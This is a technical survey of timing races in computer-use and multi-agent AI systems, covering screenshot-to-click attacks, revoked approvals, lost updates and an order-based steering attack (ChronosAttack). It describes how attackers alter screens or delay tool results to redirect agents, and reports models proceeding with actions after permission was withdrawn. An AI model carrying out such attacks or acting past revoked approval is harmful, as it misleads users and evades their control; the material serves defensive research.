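Agents that control a whole computer usually work from screenshots. The model receives an image of the screen and picks a point, and software clicks there. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With only ten tasks, the average is rough, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 9 seconds.

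Xu then tested attacks that broke one of three assumptions:

- that nothing new has appeared on the screen since the screenshot;
- that the window at the chosen point is still the same window;
- that a web page which looks the same still does the same thing.

The attacker in this study can already run software in the user's desktop session. Such an attacker could do plenty of damage without involving an agent, so the threat is narrower than in DynWeb, where the attacker only needs to control a page the agent visits.

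Xu's defence took a second screenshot just before each click and compared it with the first, around the target and across the rest of the screen. It also checked for new windows. This stopped the click in all 180 trials in which the change was visible. In the matching trials without the check, only 75 of 180 clicks landed where the attacker wanted, so the result measures detection more than harm prevented.

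When the page changed its behaviour but not its appearance, the check stopped only one of 45 clicks, and only because of an unrelated animation. Better tuning wouldn't help, since the two screenshots were practically identical. Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the page's underlying code, so it could detect some invisible changes, but it has no access to other windows on the desktop. Xu recommends combining the two approaches. Even together, they would miss a fare increase on the site's server that hasn't yet reached the page.

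### Checking again just before acting

Both defences are forms of pre-execution validation. In Jiang and colleagues' version, software in the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is planning. Just before the action, the software checks this record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, running each of the fourteen cases ten times. The agent failed every case without the check and none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the prompt about page updates made no measurable difference, as expected, since a model can't react to a change that happens after its last observation of the page.

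The check leaves a gap of its own, which they measured at about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. They also worked out how exposed it is. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. An attacker who can't observe the agent, and who makes a single change, succeeds with a probability of at most

w / (b − a).

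With a gap of 0.13 seconds and planning times spread over five seconds, the formula predicts a success rate of 2.6%. The attack actually succeeded in only 2 or 3 of 1,000 trials, depending on the strategy, because real planning times don't follow the simple model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that exploiting the gap is impractical. That seems fair for a single user, but if 10,000 agents visited the page, the attack would still succeed against 20 to 30 of them. The formula also assumes that the attacker is uncertain when the agent will act. Zheng and colleagues' forced changes show what happens without that uncertainty.

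Another weakness is that the score counts mistakes, not finished tasks, so an agent that never clicked anything would score just as well. If a password always expires before the model has finished planning, the check prevents a failed login, but the agent never logs in. On a page that changes every few seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds would have to stop every time. Kang's validity intervals have the same problem when the computation takes longer than the interval.

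False alarms make this worse. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can trigger the alert. Based on the OSWorld figures above, a check that cancelled an action after any noticeable change would stop very roughly fourteen actions for each one whose target had changed. Xu found no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but those trials ran on a quiet desktop.

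Su, Shao and colleagues tested Xu's check on 49 web tasks with pages that kept changing, including live dashboards, rotating banners and games. The success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with a large model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with a smaller one, though the smaller model's drop is within the variation between runs. Most of the large model's losses came on dashboards, where success dropped from 70% to 52%, and on short-lived notifications. Comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that invalidates the click. The checks also took 1.4 seconds per click, compared with less than 0.1 in Xu's own tests, and every cancelled click required another round of planning.

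Their alternative, NightWatch, uses a small vision model to check whether the element the agent is about to click is still there and uncovered. It can also interrupt the agent's reasoning as soon as something important changes. Success on the same tasks rose to 44.2%. When the researchers switched off the step that cancels outdated actions, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. So a more selective check can be worth its overhead, at least when the changes are accidental. NightWatch still works from screenshots, though, and would presumably miss the changes that Xu's check missed.

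### Stable references

Operating systems let a program open a file once and do both the check and the write through the open file, which is a better remedy than checking a second time. If somebody then changes what the file's name points to, the program is unaffected because it no longer uses the name. An agent in a browser can apply the same idea by acting on a named page element.

A stable reference fixes which object the agent acts on, but not what the object contains. Another program can still edit an open file, and the seller can still change the price beside the Buy button. It also matters who maintains the reference. An operating system tracks open files in records that ordinary programs can't change directly. A web page supplies its own elements, so if the page's owner is the attacker, the attacker controls the identifier the agent relies on.

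The model also shouldn't be responsible for keeping track of which version of a record it read. Many databases give each record a version number that rises with every change, so a program can request a write that succeeds only if the number hasn't changed since the program read the record. Zheng and colleagues tested this with requests from three small open models. When the software used the version number that the model had written into its request, 4.9% of operations were unsafe. In 44% of its requests, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version. When the software instead kept the number from the original read, no operations were unsafe.

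### Making the check part of the action

The only way to close the gap completely is to make the check and the action a single atomic operation, which no other change can interrupt. For example, if a booking site enforces the €80 limit as it takes the payment, the charge can't exceed the limit, however long the model takes to plan.

Somebody still has to decide what to test. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to publish a copy of a data set that has passed validation. If an auditor adds a note to the record, its version number rises from 17 to 18 and the copy is still fit to publish. If the copy fails a later validation, the version number also rises to 18. A version check blocks the agent in both cases, but a test of the validation result blocks it only in the second. The researchers compared several rules, each time forcing a change in just before the write:

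| Rule for allowing the write | Dangerous changes that got through | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unforeseen hazards that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check, then write | All | None | Not reported |
| Nothing in the system has changed | None | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| The record's version is the same | None | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| The stated conditions still hold | None | None | 5 of 5 |

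Testing the conditions let the agents complete 74% of operations safely, compared with 38% under the version check. But it protects only against problems that someone thought to list. The five hazards in the last column lay outside the stated conditions. In one, another job began using a file that the agent was about to delete, and in another, an approval expired. The version check stopped three of the five, though no one had foreseen them. When an action is hard to undo, the version check's extra false alarms may well be worth accepting.

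Some conditions also lie outside the record the agent is changing. Zheng and colleagues added a test for other jobs using the file, but the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials in which a job was registering its use at that moment. The test covered only what the database had already saved. Making both programs wait for the same lock solved the problem.

### When the approval is what changes

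Permission can also lapse between the check and the action. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reviewed 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. The other five were check-to-use failures, in which an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone had rewritten the approved script.

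A version check doesn't catch a withdrawn approval. If a manager revokes permission to release a piece of software, the software hasn't changed, so its version still matches and the release goes ahead. Testing separately for a valid approval and a matching version isn't enough either. Suppose a document is at version 8. Approval 3, which covers version 7, is still valid, but the manager has revoked approval 4, which covers version 8. Both tests pass because approval 3 is valid and approval 4 matches the current version, even though no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's rule is that a single approval must meet every condition when the action takes effect.

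Models did poorly at enforcing this themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose prompt stated the rule, then withdrew the permission partway through. When they weren't told, all five usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice stopped nearly all the unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma. In a set of coding tasks, a publishing service accepted all twelve releases for which permission had lapsed when it checked only the version, and none when it checked the approval as part of the release. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agents published to a test environment where they had permission, as their instructions allowed, so a refusal need not end the task.

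The approval and the data it covers often sit in different systems, which reopens the gap between checking and acting. When Zheng and colleagues' agents checked permission with one service and then wrote to another, every revocation that arrived in between came too late to stop the write. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact action. The reservation expires after a set time, and the service receiving the write uses it up in the same step as the write.

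The information in a refusal affects what an agent does next. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, small models retried the forbidden operation 48% of the time when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried it 1.6% of the time when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value.

### Web pages have no such operation

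Browsers don't currently let agents combine a check with a click. Jiang and colleagues propose that a browser could either briefly freeze the part of the page around the target, or accept a click with a condition attached and carry it out only if the condition still holds. Either method would close the remaining 0.13-second gap between check and click for changes on the page itself. The price could still change on the site's server, because only the site can check it in the same step as the payment.

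Attaching a price limit to the order works if the site is honest. In DynWeb's threat model, the attacker owns the page, and a dishonest seller can accept an order with an €80 limit and charge €95 anyway. Someone the seller doesn't control then has to enforce the limit. A bank that declines any charge above €80 on the agent's card would stop the overcharge, whatever the page displayed and whenever it changed.

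## Several agents writing to the same state

When several agents work on one project, any of them can change a file that another is relying on for its plan, even if each is doing exactly what its user asked. This can cause a race condition, as when two agents working for one family each buy the same trip. In a stale read, an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed. In a lost update, one agent's write erases another's.

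### Two agents and version 7 of a plan

Suppose two agents are arranging a family trip and keep a shared plan, now at version 7. One is looking for a hotel and the other for a train.

| Time | Hotel agent | Train agent | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads version 7 | | Version 7: dates only |
| 10:00:10 | Computes | Reads version 7 | Version 7: dates only |
| 10:01:00 | Saves version 7 plus the hotel | Computes | Version 8: dates and hotel |
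| 10:01:10 | Has finished | Saves version 7 plus the train | Version 9: dates and train |

The hotel has disappeared from the plan, and both agents report success. If they had taken turns, in either order, the plan would contain both bookings. Database engineers call overlapping operations serializable if the result matches what running them one at a time, in some order, would have produced, so the two agents' writes were not serializable.

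The longer a computation takes, the more likely a collision becomes. If other agents save the plan at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that one does so during a one-minute computation is 9.5%.

A stale read can cause a failure even when nothing is erased. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent reads the file utils.py and starts writing a program that calls its function f_A. Meanwhile, a second agent renames f_A to func_A. Both agents finish their work, and the new program fails because f_A no longer exists.

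Giving each agent its own files to write doesn't prevent this. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs an organization's services. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty version, and another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services for the next release. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the release agent read the service's version before the repair. The agents never wrote to the same object, but the cluster ended up with a trial copy of the faulty version, which could not have happened if one agent had finished before the other started. No alarm went off, because the copy wasn't yet serving users.

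### Lost updates in released software

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a lost update from deer-flow, ByteDance's open-source agent application. Users could see a to-do list while the agent was working, but the list disappeared when the run ended. A later step had sent an update with an empty to-do field, and the software keeps the last value it receives by default, so the empty field replaced the list. In Khan's reproduction, two to-do items disappeared under this default but survived when a merge rule combined old and new values.

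As Khan describes it, the later step erases the list no matter how fast it runs, so this is a lost update but not really a race. The merge rule meant to fix it clashed with another component that declared the same list in an incompatible form, and removing the rule brought the bug back.

A clearer race occurred in Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory. Khan had four agents simultaneously add a line to a shared block of memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, as expected if only the last write in each round survives. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises developers to have each agent write to its own section.

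LangGraph, the framework deer-flow is built on, stops with an error when two parallel steps write to the same field and no merge rule exists. Khan found that error message in bug reports or proposed changes from 34 outside projects. Developers evidently run into the problem, but the count doesn't show how often, and it misses silent losses like deer-flow's, which produce no error message.

### Four anomalies

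Khan also defined four anomalies precisely enough for software to find them in a log. All four resemble problems that database researchers already knew.

| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | A value changes after an agent reads it and before the agent saves its result | An agent books a flight for 14 June while another agent moves the trip to 21 June |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears between the agent's choice of it and the call | An administrator removes a payment tool while the model is preparing a payment |
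| Causal cascade | A result survives after the system cancels the work it depended on | An airport transfer stays booked after the system has cancelled the flight |
| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent gave | A website goes live before its database exists |

Stale generation has the following definition. Operations i and j belong to different agents, i reads an item that j writes, and

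read time of i < write time of j < write time of i,

where the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. The train agent's save meets this definition. It read the plan at 10:00:10, the hotel agent wrote a different version at 10:01:00, and the train agent wrote its own at 10:01:10.

Khan looked for stale generation in 300 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each of three tasks. It occurred in 1% of sessions where a planner finished before an executor began, 35% where three agents handled a support ticket, and 100% where an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it. Khan designed the tasks to produce different amounts of conflict, and the editing task guaranteed stale generation in every session, so the percentages are not estimates of how common the problem is.

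A stale value doesn't always affect the result either. Khan reran some of the agents' decisions, replacing the stale value, which in these cases was an empty field, with the current one. The engineer handling the ticket changed its decision in 18 of 33 cases. In the editing task, the reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, but the editor changed its decision in none of 100, because the text it was writing didn't depend on what it had read. Only about 30% of the stale generations in that task therefore made a difference.

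### Locks, version checks and snapshots

The hotel agent could lock the plan before reading it and release it after saving. The train agent would wait, read version 8, which already includes the hotel, and add the train. This works, but if each agent holds the lock for a minute, the plan can change at most once a minute, however many agents there are.

Locks can also cause a deadlock, in which two agents each wait for a lock the other holds. The system then has to cancel one agent's work. Lyu and colleagues found that agents are prone to deadlock because they read widely at the start of a task and so lock many things they may never change.

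Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had its agents manage the locks on a shared coordination file. Agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without taking one. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Some of these faults would disappear if software managed the locks, just as version numbers proved safer when software tracked them, but agents would still have to wait for locks.

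The version check described earlier, called optimistic concurrency control, lets every agent work without waiting and compares versions only when an agent saves its result. The train agent's save would fail because the plan is now at version 8, so the agent would have to read the new version and compute for another minute.

For an agent, such a retry can mean another full model run. If other agents save the plan at random moments, the formula used for the fare applies, and an attempt lasting time T succeeds with probability e^(−rate × T), so on average the agent needs

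e^(rate × T) runs.

If a run takes one minute and others save once every ten minutes, the agent needs 1.1 runs on average to save its work. That rises to 2.7 runs if others save once a minute and 7.4 if they save twice a minute. The method wastes little work when conflicts are rare, but the repeated runs make it impractical when they are common.

Snapshot isolation shows each agent the data as it stood at one moment, so the agent can't combine a new hotel price with an old budget. In its usual form, the system rejects a write if another writer has changed the same record since that moment. This check misses conflicts between different records. Suppose €200 is left in the budget, and one agent records a €150 hotel while another records a €150 train. Each agent saw €200 and wrote only its own record, so the system accepts both writes and the trip is €100 over budget. A stricter form, serializable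 snapshot isolation, catches such conflicts by also tracking what each agent read.

Khan's standard version checked what an agent had read, but only if the agent then wrote something. Stale generation still occurred in 3% of support-ticket sessions, when an agent read an old ticket and passed the task on without writing anything.

The measured costs vary widely:

| Method | Tasks | Cost in tokens | Compared with |
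|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot isolation (Khan) | Three tasks, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No detectable increase between sessions, and about 8% more on one task in a closer comparison | No control |
| Locks (Khan) | Same tasks, GPT-4o | Up to 1.6 times | No control |
| Locks (Khan) | Same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 2.3 times | No control |
| Version check with a full restart (Lyu and colleagues) | Ten pairs of conflicting tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.83 times | Agents taking turns |

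Two features of the tests make the low figures for snapshot isolation less reassuring. The 8% comes from sessions that simulated conflicts by cancelling each commit with a 5% probability. In the editing task, Khan's system discarded the reviewer's change every time, so part of the saving may come from work that was never done.

A separate experiment by Khan gives a better estimate of how many extra tokens retries use. It counted every repeated model run in 155 sessions with GPT-4o mini, with up to 16 agents competing for the same data. The percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the abort rate, or roughly one extra run per rejected commit. At that ratio, rejecting 10% of commits would increase token use by about 11%, and rejecting half would increase it by about 54%.

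Neither version checks nor locks help much when nearly every run ends in a conflict. Lyu and colleagues tested both on tasks chosen to conflict almost every time. The version check forced 0.95 restarts per trial and was slower than having the agents take turns, at 0.93 times the speed. Locks were barely faster than taking turns, at 1.04 times the speed, with 0.81 deadlocks per trial.

### Undoing what has already happened

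Locks and version checks prevent bad writes, while a compensating action repairs one afterwards, for example by cancelling a hotel booking that no longer fits the plan. A saga is a series of steps, each with a prepared reversal. A reversal doesn't always restore everything, since the hotel may charge a cancellation fee.

The system also has to find everything that depended on the cancelled step, or it will leave behind a causal cascade of results based on that step. Khan tested this with a planner, an executor that carried out the plan, and a supervisor that could withdraw it. Across 600 sessions with three models, the supervisors withdrew 120 plans. Without a rule for cancelling dependent work, the executor's result remained in all 120 cases. With the rule, the system cancelled the result every time, which meant discarding the executor's model run.

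### Leases and fencing tokens

An agent that crashes while holding a lock could block all the others forever, so engineers use leases, which are locks that expire after a set time. But an agent may still be working when its lease expires. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) shows how this can corrupt data even if the lock service works perfectly. A program takes a lease, pauses for a long time to free unused memory, and then writes as though it still held the lease.

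Such pauses are unusual in conventional programs, but an agent pauses every time the model computes. Suppose the hotel agent takes a 60-second lease on the plan and then computes for 90 seconds. The train agent gets the lease at 60 seconds and saves its change at 80. At 90 seconds the hotel agent saves its own version and erases the train agent's change.

A fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock service grants a lease, prevents this. The hotel agent gets token 1 and the train agent token 2, and each sends its token with every request. Once the plan's storage has received token 2, it rejects any request with token 1. Hazelcast, a data-storage company, describes the same sequence in its documentation. The hotel agent still loses 90 seconds of work, but the train stays in the plan.

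The storage has to check the tokens itself, and many services that agents use don't. The train agent should also send its token when it reads the plan. Otherwise, the hotel agent could save between the train agent's read and write. The storage would accept that save because it hadn't yet received token 2, and the train agent's write would then erase the hotel.

The makers of etcd, a data store that many organizations use for locks, point out that leases depend on the physical clocks of both the lock service and its users. A fencing token records only order, much like a logical clock, so it works even if either physical clock is wrong.

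### An outage caused by an old plan

A race between automated processes brought down part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025. No language model was involved in the race. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for directing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied the plans.

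1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these everywhere and started deleting plans that were much older.
4. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
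5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it every network address for that endpoint.

The delayed Enactor checked its plan only once, at the start, and the check was out of date by the time it acted. Each update was a transaction, so two Enactors could not leave an address half changed, but the transaction evidently did not test whether the plan was still newer than the one it replaced. If the system had compared plan numbers inside each update, as storage systems do with fencing tokens, it would probably have rejected the old plan.

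The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to repair it themselves. DynamoDB was disrupted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:40 a.m. on 20 October, and the failures this caused in other services lasted until that afternoon. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the race. The fault had probably stayed hidden because the Enactors normally finished quickly. A team of agents that each compute for a minute would run into the same kind of fault much sooner.

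### Two systems for agents

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) routes every read and write through a server that records which version of each item an agent fetched, so its version check doesn't rely on the model to report what it has read. When the agent saves something, the server checks whether the items it fetched are still current. Suppose an agent reads version 3 of a database's design and writes a program for it, while another agent saves version 4 of the design. The server rejects the program, even though no other agent has changed the program itself. S-Bus can therefore catch stale reads as well as lost updates.

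The server can't detect when a model relies on something it fetched earlier. Only 26% of the items that agents used in a step appeared as fetches in that step. Keeping a record of fetches for the whole session covered nearly everything the agents said they had used, but the agents overstated this, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

In a stress test, S-Bus and two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, together rejected 427,308 of 472,750 attempted writes and allowed no lost updates. The databases were as safe as S-Bus, so its advantage is mainly convenience. When all the agents wrote to one shared document, using S-Bus raised the share of documents containing contradictions from 86% to 100%. S-Bus had preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted one another. When each agent wrote its own document, S-Bus made no difference to quality.

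Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, which relies on the model's ability to judge whether a change matters. The system puts the agents in order before they start. If an agent changes something that a later one in the order has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which can ignore the change or repair the affected part of its work. When writes arrive in the wrong order, the system reverses them and reapplies them in the right order, using an inverse operation that each tool must supply. It delays actions with no inverse, such as payments, until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

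In the Kubernetes case, the release agent learned that the service's version had changed, so it corrected only the version in its trial copy. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds for starting over. Across all ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times the tokens.

The agents misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials. That might be acceptable for a trial copy of a service but not for a payment, where a plain version check is safer. CoAgent also requires agents to act only through tools that declare what they read and write. The researchers tested one inexpensive model on conflicts they constructed, so the results show how CoAgent handles a conflict but not how often a typical team would need it.

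Yang and colleagues compare the available methods in a position paper, without testing a system of their own, and conclude that neither locks nor version checks are best for every task. They suggest telling an agent what conflicted when a write fails, which CoAgent does in more detail than S-Bus. They also raise the possibility of interrupting a model as soon as its information changes, so that it doesn't finish a run that the system will reject.

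### Concurrency or poor planning?

Yang and colleagues make the broader claim that many failures researchers blame on communication or coordination are concurrency failures. The rival explanation is that agents misunderstand each other, divide the work badly or stop too early, and would do so even if they took turns.

Much of Yang and colleagues' evidence reinterprets earlier studies. In MAST, a collection of recorded failures in multi-agent systems, 36.9% of failures fall under "inter-agent misalignment", which they attribute to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan ran the detector for stale generation on the public MAST records. It could parse 600 of the 1,242 records and found no stale generation in them, which puts the rate in such records below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But few of the 600 involved agents reading and then writing shared data.

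Khan's result doesn't settle the question, because Yang and colleagues also count an agent's mailbox as shared state. Under their definition, an agent that starts work before a correction arrives has made a stale read. Khan's detector, which looked only at tool calls, would probably miss it. But the definition is so broad that it counts many ordinary communication failures as concurrency failures, which makes the claim much weaker.

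Their other examples are mixed. In Silo-Bench, a test of coordination between agents, 37.2% of failures came from submitting an answer too early. Those agents may have lacked a signal to wait, or misjudged when they were finished. A coding system called CodeR solved 22% of its problems with a graph showing which tasks depended on which, and 10% without it. The graph prevents conflicts but also serves as a plan, so either could explain the improvement.

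The best evidence that agents do worse when they share a workspace comes from CAID, another coding system. A team of agents scored 55.5% in a shared workspace, slightly less than the 57.2% of a single agent. With separate workspaces and a check when merging the results, the team scored 63.3%. Sharing a workspace seems to have lowered the team's score, although the check may also have caught some ordinary mistakes.

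At Cursor, however, replacing locks with version checks reduced the overhead but did not end the agents' confusion. Cursor later blamed a lack of structure, which meant that no single agent took on big pieces of work. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines 944 problems reported in 21 projects and identifies faults in workflow, tool integration and memory as the most frequent causes. Those categories may include some races, but the paper's opening example is a format mismatch in which a manager agent sent structured data to a tool that expected text.

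Running the same agents on the same tasks one after another separates the two explanations more directly. Lyu and colleagues did this with their ten pairs. When the agents ran at the same time without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly, and nearly all of the difference between this result and the result when they took turns must come from concurrency. But Lyu and colleagues had to write the second task in each pair themselves, because the original tasks never competed for the same data.

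How much concurrency matters depends heavily on how a team of agents shares its data. Khan ran six team designs modelled on published templates, 100 times each. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 runs of the one design with a shared workspace, and in none of the runs of the other five. Developers whose agents share a workspace can try Lyu and colleagues' comparison on their own tasks. The comparison will somewhat overstate the effect of concurrency, because an agent that goes second can also learn from the first agent's finished work.

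## Decisions that depend on the order in which results arrive

An agent's decision can depend on timing even when the agent works alone on data nobody else is changing. In the ticket example, the agent had a fare from one site while searches on two others were still running. If the model reads each result as it arrives, it reads the fastest site's offer first, and that can affect which train it picks.

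### Reading results as they finish

Many agents can request several tool calls at once, and the software around the model determines how the results are returned. Anthropic's developer guide *Parallel tool use* says to return all the results in one message. A slow tool then delays the whole batch, but if the software lists the results in the order the model requested them, the delay doesn't change what the model reads.

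Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes a different arrangement for voice agents, in which calls run in the background while the conversation continues and the software sends each result when it is ready. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, similarly runs subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) in the background by default, and each subagent's report reaches the main agent in a later turn.

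Agents can finish sooner if they don't wait for each result before making the next call. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, gave the model a placeholder for each unfinished result so that it could keep making other calls, and added the real results between turns. Web-search tasks finished 1.26 times as fast and software repairs 1.40 times as fast, with no loss of accuracy.

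An agent has a race condition when the order of results changes its decision. This differs from a race in a shared workspace because no agent overwrites anything and every result is authentic, so a lock or a version check would not catch it. It also differs from tool-effect reordering, in which the agent's own actions take effect in the wrong order.

Programmers of parallel computers have long known about this kind of race. In 2000, Kranzlmüller, Schaubschläger and Volkert described "racing messages" in *A Brief Overview of the MAD Debugging Activities*. If two messages are on their way to a program that accepts the next message from any sender, its output may depend on which arrives first, even when the input is the same. Their debugger could replay a run with the other message arriving first. Researchers now test agents in much the same way, by giving them the same results in a different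 order.

### Sensitivity and steering

In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) asked whether an attacker could influence an agent's decision just by delaying results. The attacker in their threat model can't change, add, remove or speed up any result, so checking the results' contents would not reveal the attack.

They distinguish order sensitivity from steering. A decision is order-sensitive if it varies with the order of the evidence. Steering means that somebody can use the order to move the decision towards an option chosen in advance, the target. They measured it as

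steering effect = target's share of choices in the attacker's order − its share in the natural order,

where the natural order is the one in which the tools finish if nobody interferes.

The researchers invented six decisions, each with three options, three or four reports and no correct answer. In one, the agent used reports on equity, heat reduction, tree survival and cost to choose between tree-planting programmes, each of which was best on at least one of these measures. The agent read one report per turn, noted a provisional choice each time and made its decision at the end. The researchers told it not to treat the order of arrival as a sign of importance. They tested six models across an original round of two decisions and a new round of four, with 30 trials per order. The attacker used the same order for every model.

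| Model | Cloud backup | Shipping partner | Software release | Microgrid | Tree planting | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 → 83% | 10 → 67% | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 → 13% | 13 → 20% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 57 → 93% | 80 → 90% | 3 → 3% | 100 → 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | – | – | 0 → 100% | 0 → 70% | 0 → 100% | 0 → 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 → 7% | 100 → 80% | 93 → 90% | 10 → 30% | 47 → 93% | 100 → 100% |
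| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 → 93% | 0 → 0% | 20 → 90% | 13 → 67% | 93 → 77% | 100 → 100% |

Each cell gives the target's share of choices, first in the natural order and then in the attacker's order. In the tree-planting task, the target was the programme that did best on equity. Qwen3 never chose it when the equity report came first, but chose it in all 30 trials when that report came last. Changing the order had no effect on Terra. In the cloud-backup task, the order that made Sol choose the target more often made Gemini choose it less often.

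Eight of the sixteen comparisons in the new round showed an increase too large to attribute to chance, and the smallest of these increases was 37 percentage points. In the water-supply task, three of the four models already chose the target every time, so the attacker could not raise the rate any further.

To measure sensitivity separately, Moafi and Vashagh ran the tree-planting task in all 24 possible orders, ten times each. They compared how often two trials ended in different choices when the order was the same and when it was different. They also calculated how much information the order gives about the choice,

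I(Π; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Π),

where Π is the order, Y is the choice and H is uncertainty measured in bits. The value is 0 if the order makes no difference, and with three options it can't exceed 1.58. Small samples produce a positive value even by chance, so the table gives the excess over the chance level.

| Model | Different choices, same order | Different choices, different orders | Information above chance | Target's share, lowest to highest order |
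|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10% | 13% | 0.07 bits | 0 to 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 30% | 0.40 bits | 0 to 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 52% | 0.80 bits | 0 to 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 47% | 0.32 bits | 0 to 100% |

Claude was clearly sensitive to the order, but the attacker could hardly steer it towards the target because it usually chose the target anyway. Terra was the least sensitive, and the attacker's fixed order had no effect on it. However, the most effective of the 24 orders for Terra raised the target's share from 0% to 60% in fresh trials. A model that is unaffected by one order may therefore still be affected by another.

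Finding that order took 240 observed decisions. A full search quickly becomes impractical as the number of reports grows, since eight reports can arrive in 40,320 orders, though an attacker may not need to try them all. The amount by which an order differs from the natural one predicts its effect poorly. Claude stopped preferring the target in one moderately changed order but preferred it again when the order was completely reversed.

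Part of the effect also came from how the options were labelled. Gemini's shift almost disappeared after one relabelling, while Qwen3's persisted through two rewordings of the prompts and reports.

### Four defences

Moafi and Vashagh tested four ways to stop the attacker from controlling the order. The results below come from the tree-planting task, with 30 trials per condition.

| Defence | What the model reads | Largest rise in the target's share above its natural level |
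|---|---|---|
| Wait for everything | All the reports at once, in a fixed order | Gemini, from 37% to 60% |
| Shuffle | The reports in a new random order each time | Qwen3, from 0% to 40% |
| Vote | All 24 orders in separate prompts, with a decision only if at least 16 agree | Qwen3, from 0% to 70%, with no decision in the rest |
| Summarize separately | A separate summary of each report, in a fixed order | Terra, from 0% to 3% |

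All of these defences stop the attacker from choosing the order, but every prompt still has one. About half of the 24 orders led Qwen3 to the target, so a developer who fixes the order either makes Qwen3 favour the target permanently or rules the target out, depending on the order chosen. With shuffling, Qwen3 selects the target roughly in proportion to the number of orders that favour it. Voting makes an option almost certain to be selected if most orders lead to it. For example, if 17 of the 24 orders lead to an option, a random order selects it 71% of the time, whereas the vote selects it every time.

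The evidence against simply waiting is weaker than it looks in the table. With 30 trials per condition, Gemini's rise from 37% to 60% could be due to chance. The natural order is also no more correct than any other, since it depends only on how quickly the simulated tools finished, so a defence that moves the decision away from the natural result doesn't necessarily make it worse.

Summarizing each report separately worked best by the study's measure. The model summarizes each report in a call that includes no other report, so neither the summaries nor the final prompt can depend on when the reports arrived. Under the original attack, Gemini chose the target in 27 of 30 trials and Qwen3 in all 30 without this defense, and neither chose it in any trial with the defense. The method needed five or six model calls per decision, compared with five for the undefended agent and 24 for the vote.

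But waiting for everything also makes the final prompt independent of arrival times, so that independence can't explain why summaries did better. Short summaries may reduce the influence of each report's position, though the study didn't test this.

A summary can also leave out or tone down details that would have affected the choice. Even without an attack, summaries shifted Gemini's choices by 0.30 in total variation, so about 30% of its choices would have to change to restore the original mix. The study's measure doesn't penalize a shift away from the target, though an attacker who wanted one of the other two options might have benefited from it.

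### From replayed orders to real decisions

Moafi and Vashagh replayed prepared reports in chosen orders and never delayed a live tool. Their results show how models respond to a given order, but not whether an attacker could impose that order on a working system. Software that collects every result and returns them in the order of the requests would prevent such an attack.

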